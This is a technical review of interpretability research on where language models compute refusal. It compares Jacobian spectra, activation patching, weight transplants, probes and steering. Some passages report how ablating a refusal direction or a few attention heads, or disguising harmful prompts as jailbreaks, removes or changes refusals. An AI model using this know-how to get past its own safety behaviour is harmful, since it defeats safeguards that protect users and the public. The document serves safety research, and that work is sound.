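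The MLP's largest singular value exceeded 1 at every layer. Its mean squared singular value, called χ in the last section, exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers. Both grew towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues also predicted χ quite well from just the overall sizes of the weight matrices and the average strength of the activations. This counts against using χ to find refusal, because the prediction uses no information about which features the MLP reads and writes.

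For attention, let X hold the vectors at all positions, A the attention weights and W the head's fixed linear map. A small change δX then alters the head's output by

(δA)XW + A(δX)W.

The first term comes from changes in which tokens the heads attend to, and the second from changes in the content at those tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token set-up removes the first term. Jaca and colleagues kept both terms and found that the largest singular value was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the prompt's length. Copying alone could produce such growth. If N positions all attend only to the first token, a change of length 1 at that token is copied to each of them, and the N copies have a combined length of √N.

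Normalization works against this growth. If S is the root mean square of the coordinates of x, the Jacobian of the normalization step, leaving out its learned weights, is

(1/S)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²).

The bracket removes any change along x, and the factor 1/S shrinks the rest whenever S is above 1. With S = 10, an MLP that stretches its normalized input twentyfold stretches the stream at most twofold. An MLP's singular values are therefore misleading unless one includes the normalization in front of it.

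To see the net effect, Jaca and colleagues added small random changes and followed them through whole layers. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, held steady through the middle and shrank in the last few. The early growth does not show that models decide whether to refuse in those layers, because the prompts were harmless requests, such as one for a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and the changes had no particular meaning.

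The profile also depends on what is measured. *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (Vo and Tong, 2025 workshop paper) reports the largest singular values of attention and MLP blocks in the 12-layer GPT-2 on sentences from Shakespeare. The values were high in the first and last layers and mostly between 15 and 45 in between. Condition numbers in Llama follow a similar U-shaped curve, but that curve was due to the smallest singular value. Each of these studies would give a different list of the most amplifying layers, and none of the lists is related to refusal.

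### Growth through layers and divergence during generation

Jaca and colleagues studied how small changes grow as a model writes a reply, which is easy to confuse with their growth across layers. In one pass through the network, a small change travels through the layers, each with its own weights. The model makes one such pass for every token and adds the chosen token to the text it reads next, so two almost identical starting points can lead to different replies.

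The replies rarely diverged gradually. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Once one run produced a different token, their inputs differed and they separated quickly. The growth exponent changed from negative to positive at that token.

Refusal can work the same way. Suppose that "I" has a logit of 6.00 and "Sure" has one of 5.99, and that the model always takes the top token. Changing the difference by 0.02 is enough to turn a refusal into an answer, and the rest of the reply will differ too. The reply changes because the two logits were nearly tied, not because any layer amplified the change by a large factor. An exponent computed from the two replies would mostly reflect how soon the runs reached such a tie, and could not show which layer had set the logits.

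Attention matters for this divergence. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With an intermediate-sized window, they often didn't separate either, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token.

### Why a spectrum alone cannot identify refusal

Even perfect measurements would leave a basic problem. Consider two layers with these Jacobians:

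```
A = | 4   0 |      B = | 2   0 |
    | 0   1 |          | 0   2 |
```

Suppose only the second coordinate affects refusal. Layer B then amplifies refusal more than layer A, because B doubles changes in that coordinate while A leaves their size unchanged. Ranking the layers by largest singular value would still put A first, because its largest is 4.

Other summaries of the spectrum do no better. The mean squared singular value is 8.5 for A and 4 for B, and the condition number is 4 for A and 1 for B, so both rank A first. The average logarithmic growth is the same for the two layers, because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. Effective rank puts B first, with 2 against 1.25, but only by luck. If refusal depended on the first coordinate instead, A would amplify that coordinate more, by a factor of 4 against 2, but both spectra would be unchanged. So no formula that uses only the singular values can give the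 right answer in both cases.

Singular vectors can show what a prompt is about, which singular values alone cannot. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes a model's nonlinear steps at the values they take on a given prompt, which turns the whole computation into a single matrix, and translates the leading singular vectors into words. For a harmless prompt about a bridge, the words in Llama 3.1 8B shifted over the later layers from general terms for bridges to places around San Francisco, and the model's output was "Golden". The corresponding step for refusal is to measure the gain along a refusal direction, which a later section covers.

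### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

A defender of the spectral approach could argue for comparing spectra instead of interpreting one alone. A layer's Jacobian changes with its input, so one could compute spectra on harmful and harmless prompts and look for the layers where they differ. A layer that amplifies small changes in its input much more on harmful prompts would at least be a candidate for where the model decides to refuse.

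The imagined networks from the first section suggest that this comparison would work for some mechanisms but not others. In the backup network, it would flag the step that combines the two detectors, because that step responds to small changes only on harmless prompts. In the gate network, the switch is equally unresponsive to small changes on harmful and harmless prompts, so the spectra are identical even though the switch decides whether the network refuses.

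The difference may also be small in real models. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, sampled Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B on related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. After they normalized the singular values, the spectra nearly coincided, but the directions that the Jacobians stretched most varied more. On a scale where 1 means that two Jacobians stretch the same leading directions in the same proportions, Jacobians from arbitrary inputs scored about 0.8 in early and late layers. They scored lower in the middle layers, where even Jacobians from prompts on one topic scored only about 0.5. A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts might therefore show up in the singular vectors but not in the singular values. Skifstad and colleagues did not compare spectra on those two kinds of prompt,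 and normalization would have hidden any difference in overall size.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) adds up the diagonal entries of the Jacobian of a head's attention weights for each input and uses the total as a sign of whether the model's answer is correct. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for refusal, or to have published a study that ranks a model's layers by singular values or Lyapunov exponents and checks the ranking against interventions on refusal.

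Two recent papers measure related quantities. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) follows harmful and harmless prompts from layer to layer, and finds that harmful ones align more and more with a learned harm direction while harmless ones stay flat or fluctuate. But it tracks activations, which can move apart even if no layer amplifies small differences. For example, suppose each of 32 layers has a saturated switch that adds 1 to a harm coordinate on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The difference grows to 32 while every Jacobian stays close to the identity. *The Safety Operator* (2026) analyses the spectrum of a weight change instead of a Jacobian. This is the change to a layer's weights that would have the same effect as a safety instruction in the prompt.

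The nearest thing to a direct test is by Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, on four pairs of small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and its chat version. Mosafer computed, for each layer,

amplification = |UJd| / median of |UJv|,

where U is the unembedding, J is an averaged Jacobian from that layer to the end of the model, d is the layer's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and v is a random direction of the same length. At its strongest layer, the largest chat model carried d to the output 1.35 times as strongly as a typical random direction. The smallest reached 2.79. In three of the four pairs the base model had the higher peak, and in the fourth the two were practically equal, so chat training had not made the direction stand out more.

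Mosafer then added or subtracted d at each layer and measured how well a Jacobian lens, which uses J and U to translate an activation into words, still separated harmful from harmless prompts. At the layer where amplification peaked in the largest chat model, subtracting d raised the separation score (0.5 is chance) from 0.787 to 0.807, and adding it lowered the score to 0.761. Across layers, the effect of steering correlated with amplification at −0.47 in the chat model and −0.07 in the base model. Mosafer calls the amplification profile "descriptive, not causal". These results are weak evidence against reading amplification as causal importance, because the changes in the score are about as large as the variation between repeated fits of the lens, and the experiment measured the lens's output, not whether the model refused.

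A better test would use a chat model that refuses, with prompts in its usual chat format and Jacobians that include attention to the whole prompt. The harmful and harmless prompts should have the same length. If the largest singular value of attention grows with the square root of length, harmful prompts twice as long as the harmless ones would have values about 1.4 times as high, regardless of content. The harmless set should also include requests that merely look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because otherwise the comparison may only detect violent vocabulary. Running the same prompts through the base model would show which differences existed before refusal training.

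The researchers would have to settle the ranking before patching or ablating each layer on new prompts and counting how often the model still refuses. They could also compare the ranking with existing results. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models and found that refusal depended mainly on MLPs, with layers 8 to 11 recurring in two model families. But a method that always favours layers a third of the way up would match that result without measuring anything, so a spectral ranking has to predict better than a guess based on depth alone. It should also do better than attribution patching, which needs only a gradient. With 32 layers, a rank correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and the real threshold is higher because neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. The test would therefore need several models.

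## Where patching, ablation and probing place refusal

A Jacobian ranking can be checked against the layers that interventions single out, but different interventions single out different layers. In models built on Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31), activation patching points to the last few layers, while removing the refusal direction works best at layer 12. Weight transplants give rather weak evidence for layers 8 to 11. The results disagree partly because the experiments test different meanings of "where" and partly because of how the methods work.

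### Late layers under activation patching

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied whether the way a model learns to refuse affects how it refuses. They trained each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, each example answer follows a written argument about whether the request is safe. ORPO, a form of preference optimization, teaches the model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt.

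They then tested the nine resulting models on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each pair, they ran the model on the harmful prompt, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from the harmless prompt, and calculated

effect = (r_patched − r_harmful) / (r_harmless − r_harmful),

where r is a refusal score, the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. If r is 5 on the harmful prompt, −3 on the harmless one and 1 after the patch, the effect is 0.5, because the patch has closed half of the gap.

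The effect peaked in late layers in every model. In Llama, after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, it was lowest at layer 12 and then rose gradually. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect harmful words and that layers 16 onwards carry out the refusal.

The late peak is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying only the last position's vector from the harmless run after the final layer reproduces the harmless logits exactly. Any patch that includes this vector therefore has an effect of 1, whatever the mechanism. Eight of the nine models also showed an effect at the first layer, because so little processing has happened by then that replacing the residual stream at a word amounts to replacing the word.

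The rise in between can also mislead. Suppose that a head in layer 12 and a head in layer 20 both copy a signal of harm from the instruction to the last position, and that either copy is enough for a refusal. Patching the last position after layer 16 removes the first copy, but the head in layer 20 then adds the second, so the effect is 0. Patching after layer 20 removes both copies, so the effect is 1, even though the signal at the last position was already enough for a refusal after layer 12. A late rise shows when the model can no longer recover the signal, which may be long after the signal first reached the last position.

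Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the components responsible. They shortlisted attention heads with attribution patching, then patched those heads and the MLPs directly. The component with the largest effect was usually an MLP:

| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | head 25 in layer 30 | MLP in layer 31 | MLP in layer 29 |
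| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | MLP in layer 40 | MLP in layer 39 | MLP in layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | MLP in layer 32 | MLP in layer 31 | MLP in layer 32 |

All of these heads are in late layers because the search covered only the five layers with the largest effects in the first experiment, which were all late. An important head in layer 12 could not have appeared in the table.

The same base model can end up with different components controlling refusal, depending on how it is trained. In Llama, head 25 works against refusal, so its effect is negative, at −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. With reasoning, the MLP in the last layer has an effect of 0.90, while after ORPO the effects are spread over several MLPs. No ranking based on the base model alone could match all three versions, so any Jacobian ranking has to be computed on the trained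 model whose refusals one wants to explain.

In Gemma, the patching ranking is unstable after supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO. Every component tested in these two models had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47. The effects of the five MLPs alone add up to at least 1.2, more than the whole gap between the harmful and the harmless prompt, so they must overlap. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new rankings had an average correlation with the original of only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 for the model with reasoning. For the first two models, a Jacobian ranking cannot reasonably be expected to match the patching ranking much better than the resampled rankings do.

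### Transplanted weights

Copying weights between models, a different kind of intervention, places refusal much earlier. *Localizing Safety Alignment* used two pairs of models, each with one model trained to refuse and one without that training. The researchers copied selected weights from the first into the second. In the larger experiment, on a pair with 28 layers, they kept 100 harmful prompts that the trained model refused and the other answered. After they copied all the MLP weights, the second model refused 61 of the prompts. Copying all the attention weights instead led it to refuse 8.

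The researchers then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals of any single block, with 13, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Next, the researchers added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that gained the most refusals. The total rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. No single block came close to the effect of all the MLPs together.

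Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches the study ran on smaller prompt sets, three for each pair, but two of those results depended on a tie-break. On one prompt set, five of the seven blocks in the 28-layer pair tied at 3 refusals out of 30, and in the 32-layer pair every block scored zero. In both cases, the study ranked the tied blocks by the number of safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. Which half of the network matters more also differs between the pairs. In the 28-layer pair, copying the whole second half gave 44 refusals out of 100, compared with 24 for the first half. In the 32-layer pair, the first half gave 18 out of 30 on one prompt set and the second half gave none.

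The experiments that implicate MLPs around layer 10 and MLPs around layer 30 could both be right, because they compare different things. Activation patching compares two prompts in the same model, whereas a transplant compares two models on the same prompt and so can only reveal what safety training changed. If the base model already detects harm in layer 6 and safety training leaves those weights unchanged, copying them would have no effect, even if refusal depends entirely on that layer. Safety training might also teach layers 8 to 11 to write a new signal that the late MLPs respond to. Both results would then be correct, though nobody has tested this explanation on a single model.

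Transplants can also make a model more likely to refuse in general. After all the MLP weights were copied, the 28-layer model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. The trained model had wrongly refused the prompts in that set, so the transplant carried over mistakes as well as correct refusals.

### Redundancy and the word "where"

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from one layer and removed it at every layer. One can also compute a separate direction from each layer's activations and remove it at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each procedure stopped 97 of 100 refusals, as counted by a keyword search. The remaining "refusals" were false alarms, such as an answer that happened to contain the word "cannot".

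Removing the direction at layer 12 alone turned more refusals into answers than removing it at any other single layer. But removing it at every layer except layer 12 still stopped 98 refusals out of 100, so removing it at layer 12 was unnecessary when it was removed at all the others.

The experiment shows that no single layer is a necessary place to intervene, but not that several layers compute refusal independently. Whatever layer 12 writes into the residual stream is still there when layer 13 receives it, so an intervention at layer 13 can remove it. Leaving layer 12 out of the intervention would therefore make little difference even if layer 12 computed the refusal on its own.

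To show that, one would have to remove what each layer writes and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. Suppose layers 10, 11 and 12 each write 2 units along the refusal direction, later layers add nothing to it, and the model refuses if the total is at least 3. Two ways of ablating at layer 12 then give opposite results. Erasing the direction from the stream after layer 12 removes all 6 units and stops the refusal, which makes layer 12 look necessary. Erasing only what layer 12 writes leaves 4 units, so the model still refuses.

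In this example no single layer is sufficient, because each supplies only 2 units, and no single layer is necessary, because any two are enough. No single layer is therefore where the model decides. The best available answer lists the smallest groups of layers that can sustain refusal and the smallest groups whose removal stops it. Here both lists consist of the pairs {10, 11}, {10, 12} and {11, 12}. In the backup network from the first section the lists differ, because either detector can sustain refusal but only removing both stops it.

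A ranking of single layers, whether from Jacobians or from patching, cannot show this. Searching all the groups takes a lot of compute, since a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 triples. A workable compromise is to ablate the k highest-ranked layers together and compare the result with ablating k layers chosen at random from similar depths. If the top-ranked layers affect refusal more than the random ones, the ranking is informative, even if none of those layers matters alone.

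### Between recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. If so, some of the apparent conflict over layers disappears. Yeo and colleagues tested whether recognizing harm causes refusal in chat models from the Gemma and Llama families. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

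For each of seven categories of harm, such as violence or drugs, they found the features that most affected refusal. They treated the features found in all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. They then multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the final prompt tokens, where these are most active. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Multiplying a random set of a hundred times as many features by −3 lowered them by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

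This is good evidence that harm features causally influence refusal features. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because multiplying a feature by −3 reverses it instead of removing it. The labels are also debatable, because a feature that responds to any kind of harm would appear in all seven lists, and Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature.

Jailbreaks offer a check that doesn't require altering the model. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful prompts with plainly worded versions of the same requests. Refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed. Harm features in Llama were just 10% weaker when the disguise worked, so the model apparently still represented the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma they were 49% weaker, so the disguise also seems to have interfered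 with the model's recognition of harm.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied what happens after the refusal direction appears. They added or subtracted the direction in the residual stream of three chat models and traced how the change reached the reply. In each model they did this at the middle layer where the direction worked best, which was layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Qwen3 8B. They treated each model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and estimated every edge's importance. Keeping the steered values on roughly 10% of the edges, and the unsteered values on all others, preserved 85% of the effect on the logits. The remaining edges had almost no effect by themselves.

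Most of the top-ranked edges led to MLPs or to the content that attention heads copy, and few affected which tokens the heads attend to. To confirm this, Cheng and colleagues saved each model's attention weights from a run without steering and forced the steered model to use them. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they froze the content that heads copy, it lost 64%.

Fernando and Guitchounts's exact Jacobians leave out any change in attention weights. Cheng and colleagues' result is not reliable evidence that this omission hardly matters for refusal, because steering adds the same vector at every token position, so a head picks up the refusal signal whichever positions it attends to. In an ordinary harmful prompt, the signal starts at a few words, and the model may refuse only if the right heads attend to them. The experiment also starts in the middle of the network,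 after recognition has presumably taken place.

Cheng and colleagues also compared three refusal vectors, one from a difference of means and two learned by training. The vectors point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, yet about 90% of the edges they rely on are the same. The signal is also redundant within each vector. Setting a random 40% of the coordinates to zero weakened the effect only slightly, and in Llama, 9 well-chosen coordinates out of 3,072 achieved nearly the full effect on one set of jailbreak prompts. So the same later components can respond to many different vectors, and finding a direction that causes refusal doesn't establish that the model uses exactly that direction.

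Nguyen and colleagues also tried to separate the two steps by layer. They defined recognition layers as those where the refusal direction is longest relative to the whole stream, and execution layers as those where patching has the largest effects. In Gemma trained with reasoning, the recognition layers were 22 to 26 and the execution layers were 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40. Adding the refusal direction in the recognition layers cut the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 36.0% to 17.2%, while adding it in the execution layers cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

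So the layers where patching had the largest effect were not the best places to induce refusal. Steering the earlier group also worked better in Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, where it lowered the jailbreak success rate from 32.8% to 5.6%. But it also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59% to 30%, so some jailbreaks may have failed because the model could no longer give useful answers. The name "recognition layers" also reflects a hypothesis, since a long refusal direction does not by itself show that a layer recognizes harm.

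### What probes can read

Probes detect a signal earlier than any of these interventions do. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, collected 4,982 prompts that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa, so that probes could rely less on style, and kept similar prompts together in either the training or the test set. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

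| Model | Layers | Accuracy after layer 1 | First layer at 95% | First layer at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 88.9% | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 89.0% | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 88.2% | 6 | 21 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so one layer is enough for most of the improvement over chance. Accuracy then climbs and levels off. In Llama, it stays between 98.3% and 99.3% from layer 10 to the end, so the probes give no reason to prefer layer 10 to layer 20 and don't show where the model decides to refuse, if there is such a point.

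It is also doubtful that the probes detect refusal. Each prompt's label was based on its source dataset and a filtering step. The label was the same for all three models and did not record whether the model being tested would refuse. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses, and that this may contribute to the high accuracy in early layers. A probe trained on such labels could score well just by recognizing harmful topics.

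Yeo and colleagues tested whether a probe detects harm or refusal. They trained it on plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts, then applied it to disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered. A probe that detects refusal should classify those prompts as harmless. The probe did so for only 3% of them in Llama and 52% in Gemma. Probes restricted to the refusal features did so for 66% in Llama and 85% in Gemma. The ordinary probe in Llama had evidently learned to detect harm, and would have been a poor guide to whether the model refuses.

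Even a probe with the right labels would not show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. A layer might write a perfect signal of harm into a coordinate that no later layer reads. A probe would detect that signal with 100% accuracy, but ablating it would change nothing. Trained models contain less extreme cases, such as the early harm direction that Foo and Lee removed with little effect. Training a probe selects whichever direction best separates the prompts, but later layers may depend on a different direction.

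### The last tokens of a reasoning model

For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, token position can matter more than layer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last layer's activation at the final token. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

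In several models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens. These tokens belong to a fixed template that closes the reasoning just before the answer starts. In models with better safety training, the drop was small or absent. The predicted probability peaked at about the same level in both groups. The drop was larger in deeper layers.

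The probe was trained at the final position, so its values elsewhere may be meaningless. Its training data also came from two different collections, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect the topic. But Yin and colleagues also identified a small set of attention heads that lowered the probe's score at the template tokens, and when they ablated about 3% of the heads, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded. This result makes it more likely that the drop in the probe's score reflects something the model uses.

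If this is right, a Jacobian measured at the end of the user's request would be taken at the wrong position for such a model. The model still represents the request as harmful hundreds of tokens later, and heads acting on the last few tokens of its reasoning then reverse the outcome. A ranking averaged over all positions would probably miss these heads too, because it would mix a few template tokens with a long stretch where nothing changes.

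### When patching misleads

Patching and ablation change the model's computation, so they don't have the main weakness of probes. They have other weaknesses, and several appear in the refusal experiments.

In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering one attention head hardly affected how often jailbreaks succeeded. They suspect that backup components, of the kind described in the first section, compensated for the change, which they call the Hydra effect. A simpler explanation is that many components contribute about equally, in which case changing one should have a small effect even if none of the others reacts. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to record the other heads' outputs before and after the intervention. If backup components are responsible, some of those outputs should change to compensate.

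A second problem is that interventions create activations that no real prompt produces. After a patch at the last position, for example, that position holds a vector from a request about a cake, while earlier positions still hold vectors from a request about a bomb. Later heads have to combine the two, which training did not prepare them to do. Stronger interventions can break the model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered head 25 in Llama at high strength, the model wrote "I" over and over. Refusals usually begin with "I", so a refusal score based on the first token would count this output as a refusal. On the same prompt, the model repeated the question even at a strength of zero, which should have changed nothing, so the intervention code itself was apparently disturbing the model.

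Noise can also hide small effects. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice under matched conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

Finally, a change in the refusal score does not show how selective an intervention is. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs to jailbroken models. (It uses "activation patching" to mean steering, a different technique from the one in this section.) For each harmful request that a model had answered, the repaired model was given 19 reworded versions and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. Repairs that blocked the harmful versions often made the model refuse many of the harmless prompts too, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Similarly, a layer may seem sufficient for refusal because changing it makes the model refuse almost anything.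 Such a layer controls how readily the model refuses, but it may have no part in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The layers each method finds

None of the results below are measurements of sensitivity, the only sense of "where" that a Jacobian captures directly. Three of the studies used gradients in intermediate steps. Nguyen and colleagues used attribution patching to shortlist heads, Yeo and colleagues used it to select features, and Cheng and colleagues used a version of it to score edges. Because the final results measure other things, a Jacobian ranking could be accurate and still disagree with every row. To locate refusal in a stronger sense, it should predict at least the results on necessity or sufficiency, for the same model and token position.

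| Method | Meaning of location | Layers found |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream (Nguyen and colleagues) | necessary | late layers in all nine models; in two Llama versions, a gradual rise after layer 12 |
| Patching heads and MLPs (Nguyen and colleagues) | necessary | layers 29–31 of 32, 38–40 of 42 and 31–32 of 36, from a search limited to five layers per model |
| Transplanting weights (*Localizing Safety Alignment*) | sufficient | MLPs; layers 8–11 are the best single block but weak alone |
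| Removing each layer's refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | necessary | layer 12 has the largest effect alone, but sparing it changes nothing when all other layers are treated |
| Reversing harm features (Yeo and colleagues) | necessary | no single layer; harm features act on refusal features at the final prompt tokens |
| Steering with the refusal direction (Cheng and colleagues) | sufficient | layers 12, 15 and 20, depending on the model |
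| Probing the last prompt token (Collu and colleagues) | readable | 95% accuracy by layers 4–8, 99% by layers 10–21 |
| Probing along the reasoning (Yin and colleagues) | readable | a drop at the last template tokens, larger in deeper layers |

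## Jacobian measurements aimed at refusal

A spectrum alone cannot identify refusal, because it does not show which directions affect the refusal score. Researchers can supply that information from the output side, with the gradient of the refusal score, or from the input side, with the difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt. Using both gives the most specific measurement, but if the layers treat the difference linearly, the result is the same at every layer.

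### Multiplying the gradient by the difference

Let r be the refusal score and h_ℓ the residual stream entering layer ℓ, at all token positions. The gradient g_ℓ has one entry for each coordinate of h_ℓ, which gives the rate at which r rises with that coordinate. After the last layer, if the score compares "I" with "Sure", the gradient is the difference between those two words' rows of the unembedding, apart from the final rescaling. The chain rule then carries it back one layer at a time:

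g_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ g_ℓ₊₁,

where J_ℓ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. Standard software does this for every layer in a single backward pass, without writing out any of the matrices.

Let d_ℓ be the stream on a harmful prompt minus the stream on a harmless prompt of the same length. The product g_ℓ·d_ℓ estimates how much the refusal score would fall if the harmless stream replaced the harmful one at layer ℓ. This is attribution patching applied to the whole stream. Unlike a spectrum, it excludes directions that do not affect refusal and directions in which the two streams do not differ.

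The two-coordinate layer from the first section is an example. Its Jacobian at y = 1 has rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1), and only the first output coordinate counts towards refusal. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) after the layer and (2, 2) before it. A small difference of (0.1, 0.1) becomes approximately (0.4, 0). The product of gradient and difference is 0.4 on both sides of the layer, even though the difference has become 2.83 times as long.

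This happens in any layer that treats the difference linearly. If d_ℓ₊₁ = J_ℓ d_ℓ, then

g_ℓ·d_ℓ = (J_ℓᵀ g_ℓ₊₁)·d_ℓ = g_ℓ₊₁·(J_ℓ d_ℓ) = g_ℓ₊₁·d_ℓ₊₁.

Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the product is the same at every layer. For example, if a layer makes the difference ten times as long, the refusal score becomes ten times less sensitive to each unit of it.

One might hope that an exact method would do better, but exact patching of the whole stream is just as uninformative. Once every position at some layer holds its value from the harmless run, the rest of the computation is the harmless run, so the refusal score falls to its harmless value whichever layer one chooses. The true effect is therefore equal at every layer. Where g·d does vary, the variation comes from errors in the linear approximation:

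g_ℓ₊₁·d_ℓ₊₁ − g_ℓ·d_ℓ = g_ℓ₊₁·(d_ℓ₊₁ − J_ℓ d_ℓ).

The bracket on the right is the part of the outgoing difference that the layer's Jacobian fails to predict.

### What can produce a location

These errors can be informative. In the relay network from the first section, layer 1 multiplies a dangerous topic t by a harmful intent i, and layer 2 turns the product into a refusal score. On a harmful prompt, t and i are both 1, the score is 5, and the gradient before layer 1 is 5 for each. If the harmless prompt has neither property, g·d is 10 before layer 1 and 5 after each layer. The drop correctly identifies layer 1 as the layer that combines topic and intent. But if the harmless prompt shares the dangerous topic and lacks only the intent, g·d is 5 throughout, so it doesn't show which layer combines them.

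The signal is even clearer in the gate network, where the product g·d is 0.0045 before the switch and 5 after it. The error that makes attribution patching fail there therefore also reveals the switch. In a real model, however, every layer rescales its input and passes it through nonlinear units. A jump in g·d shows that a layer's response to the difference is nonlinear, which might be true even if no decision happens there.

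Splitting the product by token position can also show the layer at which the signal moves between positions. The product for the whole stream is a sum over positions, and the sum can stay constant while the shares change. For example, two requests might differ only in the words "bomb" and "cake". The marker tokens after the request are identical, so before the first layer the difference at the last position is zero, and the position of the differing word accounts for the whole product. At the end of the network only the last position counts, because the logits for the first word of the reply come from there. Attention must therefore move the signal to the last position somewhere in between. If a single head in layer 12 does this, the last position's share jumps from 0 to 100% at that layer. The jump shows where the signal moved, but the model may have recognized the harm several layers earlier.

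One can also score each head or MLP separately by multiplying the difference in what it writes by the gradient just after it writes. In the relay network, both layers then score 5, while a layer that took no part would score 0. The scores add up to twice the actual gap between the prompts because layer 2 passes on what layer 1 wrote. If one uses the gradient at the end of the network instead, the scores add up to the actual gap, but layer 2 scores 5 and layer 1 scores 0. The choice of gradient therefore determines whether a component's score includes effects that pass through later components.

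### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from the output side, but it covers the whole vocabulary instead of a refusal score. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the Jacobian from that layer to the end of the network:

J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

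They took the average over 1,000 texts similar to those used in a model's general training. To read an activation h, one computes

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J̄_ℓ h)),

where U is the unembedding, norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. The averaging is deliberate. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the use that this particular prompt makes of it, and Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the readiness.

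The lens is closely related to g·d. Apart from the rescaling, the score for a word is the activation multiplied by an averaged gradient of that word's logit. The score for "I" minus the score for "Sure", applied to the difference between a harmful and a harmless activation, is therefore an averaged version of g·d. But researchers usually read the lens at one position, so the reading can rise when attention brings in a signal from other positions. It can also change because the averaged Jacobian fits a given prompt better at some layers than at others.

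In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are noisy and mostly meaningless. Coherent words appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the lens mostly shows the next word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the lens fails to detect content in the early layers, or those layers contain nothing that is ready to be put into words. A forum post on Gemma-4-31B, *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, adds to the doubt by attributing the apparent similarity among the early layers' lens vectors to how influence on the output is measured. If a model recognizes harm in its early layers, the lens will probably miss it.

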